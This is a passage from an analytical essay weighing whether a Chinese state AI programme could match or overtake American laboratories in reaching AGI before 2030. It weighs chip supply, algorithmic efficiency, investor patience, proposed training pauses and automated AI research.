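A more efficient method would change the balance between the two sides only while one of them kept it secret. In a simple model, a developer's effective computing power is its number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese programme and discovers a method that is four times as efficient. Its advantage grows from tenfold to 40-fold, then returns to tenfold once the Chinese programme learns the method. The side that can run more experiments is more likely to discover such methods.

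Some methods also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts designs save about 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. This favours the developer with more compute, though the effect may be modest if both developers can carry out very large runs, as a Chinese programme with 440,000 H100-equivalents could.

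The follower also gains because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Nobody knows how much AGI would take, but suppose it needed 10^28 operations with current methods. The Chinese programme's 250,000 H100-equivalents suited to training would take about three years at 40 per cent of their rated speed. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut that to less than four months. An American company with ten times as many chips, using the same improved methods, would need about 11 days. Better algorithms could therefore enable China to build AGI but still leave it second to an American company.

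### The case that China could compete

A Chinese programme would have to keep up with only one or two American laboratories, not the whole industry. Pooling could give it between a quarter and half of the new computing that one of those laboratories gets. Chinese developers have had much less than that, and have trailed the frontier by seven months on average and at times by 14. The programme could also use any chips it didn't need for serving paying customers for research.

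Better software could get more output from those chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing only the software that runs a model raised an Nvidia rack's output almost fivefold. Huawei's software is less mature, so it may have more room to improve. Chinese developers have a strong incentive to work on it because they can't simply buy more Nvidia chips. Huawei's very large systems also suit mixture-of-experts models, whose parts can be spread over many weak processors.

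The American lead also depends on investors. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow over the past year was $62 billion, down 70 per cent, and that it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. If investors lost patience, American spending could fall quickly, while Beijing could keep a 400 billion yuan programme going through a downturn.

American companies might also choose to slow down. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to train past certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on shared measures for the same purpose. If China stayed outside such an agreement, it could use the time to catch up. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that companies would keep discovering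 better algorithms during a pause without using them, and that other developers could obtain those algorithms through leaks or theft.

### The case that it could not before 2030

The gap in hardware is likely to grow for at least the next two years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to have 17.5 times the arithmetic performance of Huawei's in 2027, up from about seven times now. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is due in late 2028. By the end of that year, the state programme would have about 900,000 H100-equivalents, while an American laboratory with 8 per cent of Nvidia's output would gain nearly 8 million in 2028 alone.

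Taking the lead would also be harder than staying seven months behind, because a follower can copy the leading models' answers, read papers and avoid methods that failed elsewhere. A follower would lose most of this help as it caught up, and would then have to pay for its own failed experiments. American companies can also make copying harder by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models for internal use.

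A constant delay could matter more as AI takes over AI research. Each company would use its chips to run both automated researchers and the experiments they design, so a company with more computing power would do more of both. Davidson thinks the advantages of scale only slightly weaken the case for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms very quickly without needing new chips. If one began in an American laboratory, seven months could be a very large lead. A Chinese laboratory close behind might start its own explosion, but with fewer automated researchers.

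This case is stronger as a prediction that China won't reach AGI first than as a prediction that it won't build AGI at all by 2030, because it rests on chip production that China can't expand quickly and that Beijing's money can't replace. It could be wrong about the race mainly if the United States pauses for a long time, American investment collapses, or a discovery makes a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents enough.
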